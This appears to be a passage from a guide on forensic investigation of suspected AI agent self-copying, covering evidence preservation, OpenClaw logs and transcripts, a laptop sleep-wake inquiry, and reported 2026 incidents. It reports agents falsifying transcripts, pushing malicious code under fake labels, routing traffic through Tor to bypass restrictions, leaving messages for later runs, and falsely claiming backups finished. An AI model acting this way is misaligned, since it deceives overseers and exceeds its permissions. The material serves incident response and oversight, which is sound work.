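Other harnesses can keep a replacement waiting. According to Nous Research's *multi profile gateways*, if a second gateway in its Hermes software finds that the first is already serving its agent, it exits with a code that makes the service manager try again after a short delay. When the first gateway stops, the second takes over. An operator who stopped the first would see a different process resume the work almost at once, because somebody had configured two services.

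Sometimes the original process hasn't stopped yet. When a user asks for a stop through the gateway's chat, OpenClaw replies that it has scheduled one. The gateway finishes its current work before exiting, so a tool call shortly after that reply may belong to the old session.

### Activity nobody remembers requesting

The same request can leave different traces. Gruber and Hilgert found that when a user asked OpenClaw for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist that OpenClaw prompts the agent to follow every 30 minutes by default. When the agent edits the file, it is leaving itself instructions on the user's behalf, and the transcript should contain the request. An investigator who found only the edited file might not realize that the user had asked for the reminder. The scheduled job can be harder to trace because it may run in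 a separate session, so its activity doesn't appear in the main transcript.

Agents also leave programs running after fairly ordinary requests. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a user asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and to watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash pointed out that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later, but it left the first two running. In another test, a second agent, Flux, was supposed to keep a conversation going with Ash and created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

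The researchers were trying to provoke endless loops, but their requests were harmless. The scripts do count as persistence, since they remained after the conversation that produced them ended. But they contained no copy of the agent, and the user's request explains them without assuming that the agent wanted to survive.

Broad instructions can lead an agent to create many more recurring jobs. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes the operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun, who had told the agent to create scheduled reminders for almost everything and manage them itself. Its work included finding and fixing bugs in open-source projects and blogging about it. An investigator with access only to the machine would have found recurring jobs that the agent had written and maintained, and could reasonably have suspected that it was keeping itself going. The jobs existed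 because of the operator's instruction, though that doesn't excuse what the agent did with them.

OpenClaw lets an agent hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own transcript. Gruber and Hilgert note that messages labelled "user" in that transcript may come from the parent agent. An investigator who reads only the subagent's transcript could think a stranger was instructing a second agent. The parent's transcript should contain the tool call that started the subagent, and the session index may also name the parent. The subagent is a second instance on the same system, but starting one is a normal function of the harness.

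An autoscaler may add instances of a service without the agent having any part in the decision. It follows a rule, such as adding an instance whenever processor use passes 80%. In the Kubernetes tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agents themselves added instances to an overloaded service. Because high load can lead to either, investigators can tell the two cases apart only from the record of who requested the change.

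An agent can also be wrong when it reports a copy of itself. While Flux was talking to Ash on Discord, a chat service, the software passed Flux's own messages back to it, and Flux thought they came from a second Flux. It decided that the two might have come from identical workspace files and began posting its source code to compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. In an earlier incident, a user kept two of the agents replying to each other by stepping in every few messages. The agents' owner saw what looked like an endless exchange, panicked and took Flux down.

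### Entries that appear twice or at the wrong time

Log software can make one event look like two, or make an event seem to have happened later than it did. A program that forwards entries to a central store often resends a batch if it doesn't get an acknowledgement, and the store may keep both copies. A laptop that was offline may send an hour of entries when it reconnects. If the store sorts them by arrival time, an agent can seem to have been working after somebody stopped it.

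Time zones cause a similar problem when an investigator combines records from several systems. Discord's timestamps might put a message at 03:17 UTC on 15 February, while a laptop in California records the same moment as 19:17 on 14 February. An investigator who overlooks the eight-hour difference will check the wrong period of the laptop's activity. Both kinds of timestamp appeared in a February 2026 inquiry into an agent that answered from a laptop with its lid closed.

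### The DarkWake inquiry

Peter Kwangjun Suk ran two agents, AeonByte and Síofra, on the same MacBook Pro. On 14 February, Suk closed the laptop's lid at about 19:02. At 19:17:47, Suk sent AeonByte a message on Discord, and AeonByte answered seven seconds later. Síofra never answered a message sent 80 seconds after the first. Suk wondered whether AeonByte had started itself on another machine.

The published account, *The Forensics*, comes from Suk's own group. It reports that AeonByte answered from the laptop during a brief wake and made no copy. FootGun, another of Suk's AI agents, did the analysis and narrates the report as a "cyborg noir detective", so one agent in the group was investigating another. The group also published the conversation behind the report as *Raw Transcript*. Both documents include selected lines from the power log, which are enough to check the timing but not to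 verify the log itself.

According to the log, data waiting to go out through the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware kept putting the laptop into DarkWake, a state in which macOS briefly runs the processor and network with the screen off.

| Time on 14 February (Pacific) | Laptop | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 19:17:18 | Wakes for 45 seconds | |
| 19:17:47 | Awake | Suk writes to AeonByte |
| 19:17:54 | Awake | AeonByte answers |
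| 19:18:03 | Goes to sleep | |
| About 19:18:11 | Wakes for 45 seconds | |
| 19:18:56 | Goes to sleep for 119 seconds | |
| 19:19:07 | Asleep | Suk writes to Síofra, with no reply |
| 19:20:55 | Wakes | |

FootGun doesn't give the start of the second wake, but it can be calculated from the 45-second length. The message to AeonByte arrived 29 seconds into the first wake, and the reply went out nine seconds before the laptop slept again. Suk wrote to Síofra after the second wake ended, and the message arrived 11 seconds into the longest sleep in the sequence, so the laptop couldn't respond.

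The reply to AeonByte's message was less of a coincidence than it seems. Judging from the log lines in the two accounts, the laptop was awake for about 180 of the 209 seconds between 19:15:27 and 19:18:56, so a message sent at a random moment in that period would probably have arrived while it was awake.

The laptop's long sleep explains why Síofra didn't reply immediately, but not why there was still no answer after the laptop woke again at 19:20:55. FootGun's timeline calls that wake "too late" without giving a reason. Both agents had lost their Discord connections at 19:12:56, and perhaps Síofra's didn't come back in time to receive the message.

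FootGun considered several theories before settling on this one. It first suggested that the incoming message had woken the laptop, but dropped the idea when Suk objected that a message to Síofra, on the same machine, should then have worked too. Suk wrongly assumed that the laptop would respond to both messages in the same way. A better reason to reject the theory is that the laptop was already awake 29 seconds before the message arrived.

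FootGun next proposed that AeonByte's message had been queued before the laptop went to sleep. It told Suk which records would test this, and when Suk supplied some of them, FootGun admitted that the theory was wrong. The system logs showed that the laptop had woken repeatedly. FootGun now thought that AeonByte had reconnected to Discord in time and Síofra had not, and it said it had the full picture. But Suk had left out the power log FootGun had asked for, which was the only record showing that the laptop was asleep when Suk wrote to Síofra. FootGun had also said the wakes lasted about 15 seconds, although the times in its own message put them at 45.

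Two independent sources offer some support for the mechanism. In *Wakes (CalendarDate), although related UI settings are off*, a November 2025 post on Apple's developer forum, a MacBook owner with no agent problem complained of five overnight wakes of 45 seconds each. A maintenance timer caused those wakes, so the trigger was different. Apple's *Turn Power Nap on or off on Mac* describes sleeping Macs that wake periodically to check mail and, when plugged in, to run backups.

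FootGun recommended turning off two power settings, Power Nap and TCP keepalive, but the forum post casts doubt on that fix because both were already off on the forum user's Mac. OpenClaw also cautions that changing power settings reduces this kind of waking but doesn't eliminate it. FootGun's other recommendation, to stop the gateway before closing the lid, is more reliable, though it would not have stopped all of Suk's agents because two others ran on a separate server by design.

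FootGun gave two further reasons for concluding that AeonByte had stayed on the laptop. One was that the reply came from the same process ID as before. The operating system assigns this number to each running program, so an unchanged ID over a few minutes suggests that the gateway hadn't restarted. Together with a log entry for the message, the ID places the reply on the laptop. It can't rule out a copy elsewhere, because process IDs are unique only within one machine and a second gateway on another computer would write to its own log.

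The other reason was that AeonByte's Discord login came from the laptop's usual IP address, the network address Discord's servers see. This counts against a copy on a rented server, but computers in one home or office often share a public address, so it doesn't exclude another machine in the same building. The evidence for the match is also weaker. FootGun's report mentions the match, but *Raw Transcript* doesn't show anyone checking an address. The report lists process IDs on every message and alerts for unfamiliar addresses among the records the group lacked.

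AeonByte used an Anthropic model through an API, so at most it could have started its harness on another host. Anthropic's record of where the requests came from would have been more direct evidence of whether that happened than anything on the laptop, but neither account mentions anyone asking for that record.

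## What records must exist beforehand, and what should be saved first?

Some of the records that could explain an alarm last only minutes or hours, and common first responses, such as restarting the agent, can erase them. An operator therefore has to start saving evidence before knowing whether the agent copied anything. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002, RFC 3227), a standard reference, advises investigators who must choose between collecting data and analysing it to collect first.

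### The first hour

Investigators save the shortest-lived data first, a sequence they call the order of volatility. Brezinski and Killalea's example runs from the processor's registers through memory and temporary files to disks, then logs on other machines and archived backups. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published in 2006 by the US standards agency NIST, gives a more detailed order for a computer that is still running. It starts with network connections and login sessions, because a connection can time out while the investigator is doing something else. Memory comes next, then running processes, open files, network settings and the clock.

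Both documents are much older than AI agents. The table applies their principle to a machine that runs one.

| Save | What it can show | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Open network connections and login sessions | Which other machines this one is exchanging data with | A timeout, or disconnecting the network |
| List of running processes, their parents and open files | What started an unexplained process, and which program has the weights open | The process ending |
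| List of programs using GPU memory | Whether something the size of a model is in use | Stopping the inference server |
| Contents of main memory | Recent commands, keys, and conversations that the harness never wrote to disk | A restart or loss of power |
| Temporary logs and files | Tool calls and errors from the last day or so | A restart, or routine deletion |
| The container's writable layer | Files the agent created or changed inside the container | Deleting the container |
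| Disks | Weights, transcripts, settings and scheduled tasks | New data overwriting old |
| Provider and cloud records | Where API requests came from, and who created new machines | The provider's deletion schedule |

NIST puts memory ahead of the process list. Here the process list comes first because it takes seconds to save, whereas a GPU server may have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, which take much longer to copy. Copying the contents of GPU memory is harder still, and few teams will be ready to do it. A list of the programs using GPU memory and how much each one uses is quick to save, and is often sufficient to show that an inference server was running.

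How much main memory matters depends on the harness. Gruber and Hilgert compared OpenClaw with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. An earlier study had found that AutoGen kept its agents' conversation only in memory, so ending the program would lose it. OpenClaw writes its transcripts to disk, so less evidence is lost if it stops suddenly, but it doesn't save the exact text it assembles for each request to the model.

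A container stores changes to its files in a writable layer on top of its read-only layers. Stopping the container leaves the writable layer on disk, but deleting the container removes it, and many systems delete stopped containers automatically. An engineer should copy the writable layer or turn off automatic deletion before stopping the container.

Provider records are at the bottom of the table because they usually last longest, but the operator should still ask the provider within the first hour to preserve them, because the request may take time to go through. NIST notes that getting an internet provider's records typically requires a court order, and an AI company may also want a formal request before it releases more than the customer's own account data.

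Both guides recommend running the collection tools from read-only media, because an intruder may have replaced the computer's own programs. The same precaution makes sense if the agent had administrator rights, though an altered operating system can still give false information to a clean tool.

Asking the agent what it did can wait until someone has saved a copy of the session. The agent's answer becomes part of the transcript, and in a long session the harness may summarise older messages to make room for new ones.

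### Stopping the agent without losing its memory

Switching the machine off ends any harm the agent is doing there, but it also erases everything in memory. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down until all the evidence has been collected, partly because an attacker may have changed the shutdown scripts to destroy it. NIST warns that even disconnecting a computer from the network can lose important information, and Brezinski and Killalea warn that some programs wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline.

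Leaving the agent running is also risky, because it may change or delete files, and anything it writes to disk can overwrite the remains of files it deleted earlier. If the agent is contacting people or sending data out, the operator should cut it off at once and accept the loss of evidence.

Investigators can often pause the agent instead of choosing between stopping it and preserving its memory. A paused container keeps its programs in memory but doesn't let them run, so the agent can't act while the investigator makes copies. Virtual machine software can usually save the whole machine, including its memory, to a file. This often fails when the virtual machine has direct control of a GPU, so operators of GPU servers should test it before an incident.

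The operator should turn off automatic restarts before pausing a container. Kubernetes, for example, may treat a paused container as a failed one and replace it. The operator would then lose the evidence, and the new process would seem to have come back by itself.

The effect of isolating a machine from the network depends on where the model runs. If the agent uses a model through an API, blocking the network cuts the harness off from the model, so the agent can't choose new actions. Its processes and memory stay in place, and scripts it has already started may continue. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can keep working offline and may delete files, so the operator needs to pause it as well. In either case, the operator should save the list of open connections first.

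Isolation does not stop a copy of the harness that is already on another host. If such a copy might exist, the operator should also cancel the provider key it would use.

In the Monday morning example, the engineer has found a folder and a returning process but no sign of data leaving. A sensible order would be to save the lists, pause the agent, and then copy memory and disks. If the network graphs showed a large transfer in progress, the engineer should block the network first.

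If investigators have to turn the machine off, a normal shutdown closes files properly, but it deletes temporary files and may clear the swap file, which the system uses as extra memory. Pulling the power cord preserves both but can corrupt open files. NIST generally prefers a normal shutdown where sudden power loss would corrupt data, unless the temporary files are important or a malicious program might react to the shutdown.

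### How a restart can erase the evidence

In OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3, the version Gruber and Hilgert studied, a restart can clear logs more than a day old. If the process that came back on Monday morning was an OpenClaw gateway, the restart could have deleted Friday's log before the engineer noticed the process. That log covered the session where the agent wrote that it had backed itself up.

Friday's transcript would still exist, but the investigator could no longer check it against OpenClaw's log, which separately records the start and end of each tool call. Gruber and Hilgert point out that a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may indicate tampering.

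Entries in the list of subagent runs can disappear even sooner, because they last only about an hour by default. A subagent that started at 09:00 may be missing from the list by 10:30, although its transcript will often still be on disk. Deleting a session renames its transcript but leaves it on disk, so an investigator who finds an empty session list should check the transcript folder.

Later versions work differently. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the software keeps sessions in a database, and when a user deletes one it saves a compressed copy. Other records don't last as long:

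- Separate sessions for scheduled tasks leave the session store after 24 hours by default. The history of when each task ran normally lasts seven days.
- Each agent has a default budget of 10 gigabytes for session data. When it exceeds this, OpenClaw begins removing old material, starting with the oldest archives of deleted and reset sessions.
- OpenClaw still removes dated logs after 24 hours. It also starts a new log file at 100 megabytes and keeps up to five older ones, so a day's log has room for roughly 600 megabytes.

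A busy agent can therefore push out older evidence without a restart. Investigators should record the version before relying on any of these periods. They should also copy the temporary log folder separately, because it is normally outside the main OpenClaw folder and a backup of that folder will miss it.

The operating system's own log can be just as short-lived. The Eclectic Light Company's *Please don’t delete your logs* (2025) explains that a Mac keeps its system log at a fairly constant size by removing entries that have passed their retention time. On a Mac that writes many entries, the log may go back only a few hours.

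### Making copies that other people can check

Investigators make an image of the disk, which is a copy of every bit on it. Unlike a normal copy of the folders, an image includes the unused space, where parts of deleted files may remain. Brezinski and Killalea recommend making a second copy from the first and analysing only the second, because opening files can change their last-access times.

The investigator then checks that the hashes of the original and the image match. Anyone can recompute the hash later to see whether the image has changed. The two guides list tools for SHA-1, but researchers have since produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 is a better choice today. A hash can't reveal changes made before the investigator computed it.

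A disk that is still in use changes during copying, so its hash may never match that of the image. On a cloud server, it is usually easier to take a snapshot and then image the snapshot.

Imaging every disk on a GPU server may take most of a day. NIST suggests setting priorities by the likely value of the data, how soon it will disappear and how much work it takes to collect. Weights files are large but don't change in normal use, so an investigator could hash them in place and start by copying the smaller disks that hold the logs and transcripts. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 240-gigabyte folder would take about four minutes.

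Investigators should keep a written record of who found each item and when, who has handled it since, what they did to it and where they stored it. This record, called the chain of custody, matters as much as the hashes. NIST recommends keeping it whenever it is unclear whether the evidence will be needed in a legal or disciplinary case.

Brezinski and Killalea also advise noting how far each computer's clock differs from UTC, who was present and what they were doing. An engineer who logs in, lists files and restarts a service leaves traces, and without these notes a colleague looking at them a week later could mistake them for the agent's.

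### The AI Security Institute's alarm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced an alarm of this kind in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents running on seven models were attempting a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

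On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

An agent was trying to deceive real people, so stopping everything was the right decision, regardless of what was lost from memory. AISI still had the transcripts. Over the following days, staff searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

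The response took an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the most serious episode from AISI's technical report. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation live, and its general security monitoring detected the traffic afterwards.

Even that depended partly on the agent's choice of Tor, which it used to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An ordinary connection to GitHub might not have stood out on a machine that was allowed to use the internet. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

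AISI doesn't describe any agent copying its weights. But one agent left public messages on GitHub telling later runs how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. Because the messages were on another company's website, an image of AISI's disks might not have included them. The agent behind the malicious code also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI later asked the website to remove the pages. An investigator should save such pages and their edit history before making that request.

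### Records to set up in advance

Investigators can't recover evidence that no system recorded. The most useful precaution is probably to send logs to a separate server where the agent has no account. NIST recommended central log servers in 2006 as a defence against tampering. An agent that took control of its machine could stop sending entries or send false ones, but it couldn't delete entries that had already reached the server. OpenClaw can export its logs to an outside collector, but an operator has to set this up.

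Every recorded action should have a UTC timestamp and the identity of the machine that carried it out. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had no times on individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. OpenClaw's log entries include the machine's hostname where available, but this is weak evidence in a copying case because a clone of a whole virtual machine normally has the same hostname. An identifier that the cloud platform assigns to each machine is better, because a clone receives a new one.

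An inventory of weights files would resolve many alarms in minutes. It should list each file's location, size and hash, and the person or job that put it there. Training jobs can add their checkpoints automatically. In the Monday morning example, the engineer could look up the hashes of the files in the unexplained folder to see whether they match a known model. Even if they match, an agent could have copied a listed file exactly, so the files' location and owner would matter more than the match.

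The operator also needs a record of how much data each machine normally sends and where it goes. At one gigabit per second, sending 240 gigabytes takes at least 32 minutes, so even hourly totals should show a transfer of that size. The totals are much easier to interpret with a few ordinary weeks for comparison.

### Why an ordinary log is not an audit trail

Most agent logs exist to help developers fix problems. An investigator can use them to infer what probably happened, but an audit trail should let an outsider verify it without trusting the agent or the operator. The program that records actions must therefore capture all of them, be simple enough for somebody to check, and give the agent no way to alter or bypass it. A harness on a machine where the agent has administrator rights doesn't meet this standard.

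Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to analyse the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research says that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it and METR evaluated, all on a small scale.

Linked hashes can make later edits visible. The recorder computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

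hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins them, and H is the hash function applied to the result. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An agent that could rewrite the whole file could also recompute every hash, so the operator has to send the latest hash to a separate machine at regular intervals. If this happens every minute, editing anything more than a minute old will produce a mismatch, and so will deleting the end of the log. The recorder can also sign each entry with a secret key that the agent can't read. Changing the key often and destroying the old ones prevents someone who steals today's key from forging yesterday's entries.

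Linking log entries with hashes doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the harness recorded a command that never ran, the hashes would preserve the false entry. A script running in the background might not appear in the harness's log at all. The recorder should therefore run where the agent can't access it. An operator who can make only one improvement will usually gain more from moving the logs to another machine than from adding hashes to logs that the agent can still write to.

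### Storage and privacy

Text logs take up fairly little space. AISI's 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages, or over 1,700 per run, according to *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), though reading them all by hand would take weeks. Disk images take up much more space. Keeping a full daily copy of a single 240-gigabyte model would require about 88 terabytes a year, while an inventory of its hashes would take a few kilobytes. Totals of network traffic are also far smaller than recordings of everything the machine sent.

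Privacy is the harder problem. An assistant's transcript may include private messages, medical details and passwords, and a copy of memory may hold secrets from every program on the machine. OpenClaw masks sensitive values before saving them, but describes this redaction as best-effort. Brezinski and Killalea recommend that an investigation not give anyone access to information they couldn't normally see. In practice, this means limiting who can open the evidence and recording each time someone does.

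Linked hashes can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data, because removing one entry breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the messages separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. Adding a random value to each message before hashing it prevents anyone from identifying a short message by guessing. The operator can then delete a message and its random value and still check the rest of the chain.

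## What can a transcript prove, and when is it wrong?

A transcript is usually good evidence of what a model asked its harness to do. It is weaker evidence of what then happened on the computer, and weaker still when the agent is describing its own behaviour. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents put false results into their transcripts. An investigator therefore needs to know who or what produced each line, and whether a record from another source agrees with it.

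### How OpenClaw records a session

Gruber and Hilgert found that session transcripts were the richest source of evidence in OpenClaw. In the version they studied, an index file matches each session's readable name to a long unique ID, and the transcript is a text file named with that ID.

The file begins with the session's ID, the time it started and the folder the agent was working in. Each later line is an entry with its own ID and the ID of a parent entry. The entries include messages, visible reasoning, model changes, tool calls and results. If an entry refers to a parent that isn't in the file, a line may be missing. An unbroken sequence is only weak evidence that the file is unaltered, because someone can change an entry's text without changing its ID.

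A tool call and its result are separate entries with a shared identifier. The call gives the tool's name and the details of the request. The result gives the output, the time and whether there was an error. For a command, it may also include how long the command took and its exit code, which is normally zero if the program succeeded. Investigators should use the identifier to match each result to its call, since a result may not come directly after its call.

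The tool call that starts a subagent contains the task and the new session's ID, which an investigator can use to find the subagent's transcript.

Scheduled tasks have their own histories, which list when each run happened and how it ended. If an agent was active at 3 a.m. and no user had written to it, a matching entry in a task's history would explain why it was running.

The transcript also records how many tokens the model used for each reply. An operator could add these up and compare the total with the provider's bill. A much larger bill might mean that a second agent is using the same key, although a colleague's script could also explain the difference.

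### Five kinds of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert divide the evidence about an agent into five kinds. The last column applies them to a suspected copy.

| Kind of evidence | Where OpenClaw keeps it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Visible reasoning in transcripts | Did the agent plan to make a copy? |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, persona files and credentials | Which model was it using, and what could it access? |
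| Knowledge | Memory files and the user's profile | What had it learned about backups or a coming shutdown? |
| Communication | Messages, received files and channel settings | What did the user ask for, and what did the agent tell them? |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls, results and histories of scheduled runs | What did it try to do, and what came back? |

Transcripts directly record the agent's reasoning, communication and actions, but give only indirect evidence of its configuration and knowledge. For example, if the agent edited a memory file, the transcript may contain the new text, but it won't show a change that the user made to the file in a text editor.

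The researchers developed these categories from OpenClaw, then checked them against published lists of evidence from AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-specific evidence in those lists fitted the categories. This test was fairly limited, and the researchers' own experiments covered only files on disk, not memory or network traffic.

The "actions and effects" category is too broad for a copying claim. A transcript can contain a request to copy a file and a result reporting success, but the copied file itself is outside the transcript. An investigator should distinguish between the request, the reported result and the file.

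### "I have backed myself up"

The Monday morning example began with a sentence in Friday's transcript. Here is an invented version of that session. The agent runs on the company's own machines, and "store-2" is the second machine, where the engineer later found the 240-gigabyte folder.

| Line | Time | Entry | Type | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:02:10 | The user asks the agent to make sure nothing gets lost over the weekend | Statement by the user | The chat service's copy of the message |
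| 2 | 16:02:14 | Visible reasoning: a backup would be sensible and should include the agent's own files | Statement by the agent | None |
| 3 | 16:02:15 | Call A1: copy the workspace folder to store-2 | Request | OpenClaw's runtime log |
| 4 | 16:02:17 | Result of A1: 41 files copied, 52 kilobytes, exit code 0 | Reported result | The 41 files on store-2 |
| 5 | 16:02:19 | Call A2: copy the model folder to store-2 in the background | Request | OpenClaw's runtime log |
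| 6 | 16:02:20 | Result of A2: command started, process 4127 | Reported result | Process records, network totals and the files on store-2 |
| 7 | 16:02:24 | Message to the user: "I have backed myself up." | Statement by the agent | The evidence for lines 4 and 6 |

Lines 3 and 4 indicate that the agent asked to copy its text files and that the copying program reported success. If the 41 files are on store-2 and their hashes match the originals, the engineer can be fairly sure that this part happened.

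The copy of the model is less certain. Line 6 shows only that a command started. A transfer of that size needs at least half an hour over a one-gigabit connection, but the agent announced after four seconds that it had finished. Unless the two machines shared storage or had a far faster connection, the agent's statement was false at the time. The copy may have finished later, or it may have failed at 16:10, after the agent had stopped checking. The transcript doesn't show which happened, but an investigator can find out by checking the files on store-2.

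Even if both copies succeeded, no line contains a command to start an inference server or a harness on store-2. On this evidence, the engineer has found a copied weights file but not a replica. If lines 3 to 6 were missing, the session would contain no evidence of copying, only the agent's claim that it had happened.

The user may have seen only line 7. Gruber and Hilgert found that, with some models, OpenClaw sends the user the final answer but leaves out the reasoning and tool calls. A user could honestly remember being told about a backup and not know that it included the model.

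### The July 2026 transcripts

The main evidence on how transcripts can be wrong comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, which many AI companies don't release.

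The investigators agreed to answer seven questions and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't access its systems directly or run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise.

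METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits. It acknowledges that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent. This is a good reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out, but a weaker reason to doubt that agents falsified transcripts, since OpenAI had little to gain from that finding.

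### When the agent's account is wrong

Agents can give false accounts without trying to deceive anyone. PHASEONE10841, which founded the main message board, concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own messages had inspired them. Other agents set up scripts to report when the benchmark's scorer read a particular file. Some of them then set off the alert by opening the file themselves, and apologised on the board. An investigator who read only the alerts would have thought that the scorer had read the file.

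A plan is also weak evidence that the agent carried it out. One agent ended its reasoning by deciding to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. METR included the case but said it was unclear from its notes whether the agent had run the experiment. An agent that writes "I should copy my weights before the shutdown" has revealed a possible intention, but the investigator still needs to find the tool call.

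Agents sometimes misdescribe their actions deliberately. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. File and folder names deserve the same suspicion, because an agent can call a folder "backup" whatever it contains.

Names on messages can mislead too. Agents on the board chose their own names, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's. One agent admitted to doing this by accident. On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message, but METR counted only 429 signed messages from 19 agents, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. METR traced messages back to the transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. Without that work, an investigator could not have told whether two messages from "PHASEONE" came from one agent or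 two.

For the same reason, asking the agent later what it did produces another statement to check. The answer may help the investigator decide where to look, but it can't confirm the original claim.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

OpenClaw can save only the reasoning that the model's provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries, together with data that investigators can't read, instead of the full reasoning. They still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. But the full reasoning may mention copying even when the summary doesn't.

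A model's full reasoning can also leave things out. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies by AI companies and independent researchers in which models often failed to mention information that had shaped their answers. For example, a model might copy its files because it had read about a planned shutdown, but write only that backups are good practice. The investigator would then need to check what the model had read before it made the copy, since its explanation could be true and still omit the most important reason.

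The agents' reasoning in the July transcripts was unusually frank. They discussed cheating and how to fool the scorer, and METR found no sign that they had altered their reasoning to fool it. At least one agent thought its reasoning might not be recorded. An agent that believes this has less reason to disguise its reasoning, so the reasoning is probably better evidence of what these agents wanted than their messages to other systems. Reasoning is weaker evidence for agents that expect someone to read it.

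Giving the agent Friday's request again can't by itself confirm or rule out an explanation of what it did, because the same request can leave different traces, as Gruber and Hilgert's reminder requests showed. When they repeated actions under conditions as fixed as they could make them, configuration files and folder layouts came out the same, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and memory entries did not. If the agent copies only its notes when the engineer repeats the request, it could still have copied the model on Friday. If it does copy the model, the repeat is useful because it shows that the agent was capable of doing so, but it doesn't establish that the agent did so on Friday.

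### Summaries and missing lines

A harness may summarise the older messages in a long session, a step called compaction. OpenClaw marks the point in the transcript where this happens. After that point, the agent may be working only from the summary, even if the original messages are still in the file. If the summary reads "backup complete" when the command had only started, the agent will probably repeat the mistake in good faith.

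An investigator who finds a compaction entry should compare the agent's later claims with the original tool results. The entry can also help explain a sudden change in behaviour, because the compaction summary may have dropped or added an instruction.

Other losses are harder to see. Most of the July transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' containers sometimes reset. A reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Someone reading its transcript could easily have concluded that a copy had posted them under its name.

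Another message appeared about three and a half hours after the posting agent's transcript ended. METR attributed it to a background script that the agent had started earlier and that posted automatically. METR thought the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but couldn't rule out that only the container had kept running. An operator who sees activity after a session ends has the same two explanations to consider before suspecting a replica.

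METR used the message board to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. On its second visit, it took a random sample of 100 messages and identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. It could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts it had at the time. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them look more complete than they were.

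For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for use of the board. METR drew another 100 messages and matched 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. It attributed six more to agents in the set and could not identify the author of the last one. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The board did not record all communication, because some agents had exchanged files and messages elsewhere.

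An operator can run a smaller version of this test by choosing some effects that certainly happened, such as new files on store-2 or messages in a chat service, and looking for the tool call behind each one. If several have no matching call, the transcripts are incomplete, and finding no copying in them is only weak evidence that none happened.

### Calls that are missing from the transcript

OpenClaw's runtime log can reveal a deletion from the transcript, because both use the same identifiers for tool calls. If someone removed lines 5 and 6 from the invented session, the transcript would show a harmless 52-kilobyte backup, followed by a fairly accurate statement about it. The log would still contain call A2, provided the investigator had saved the log in time.

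The investigator should check whether the call belongs to a subagent, a scheduled run or a deleted session before treating the mismatch as tampering, since any of these may have its own transcript. A crash could also have stopped OpenClaw before it saved the entry. If none of these explanations fits, deliberate deletion becomes much more likely, although the log alone doesn't show whether the agent or a person did it.

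OpenClaw writes both records, so agreement between them is only limited confirmation. An agent that can edit the transcript may be able to edit the log too. A false result could also appear in both if OpenClaw could not detect that it was false. The copied files on store-2 or the network equipment's own records would be better confirmation.

### Estimating when things happened

To estimate the times missing from the July transcripts, METR found places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. It then spaced the actions between those points evenly.

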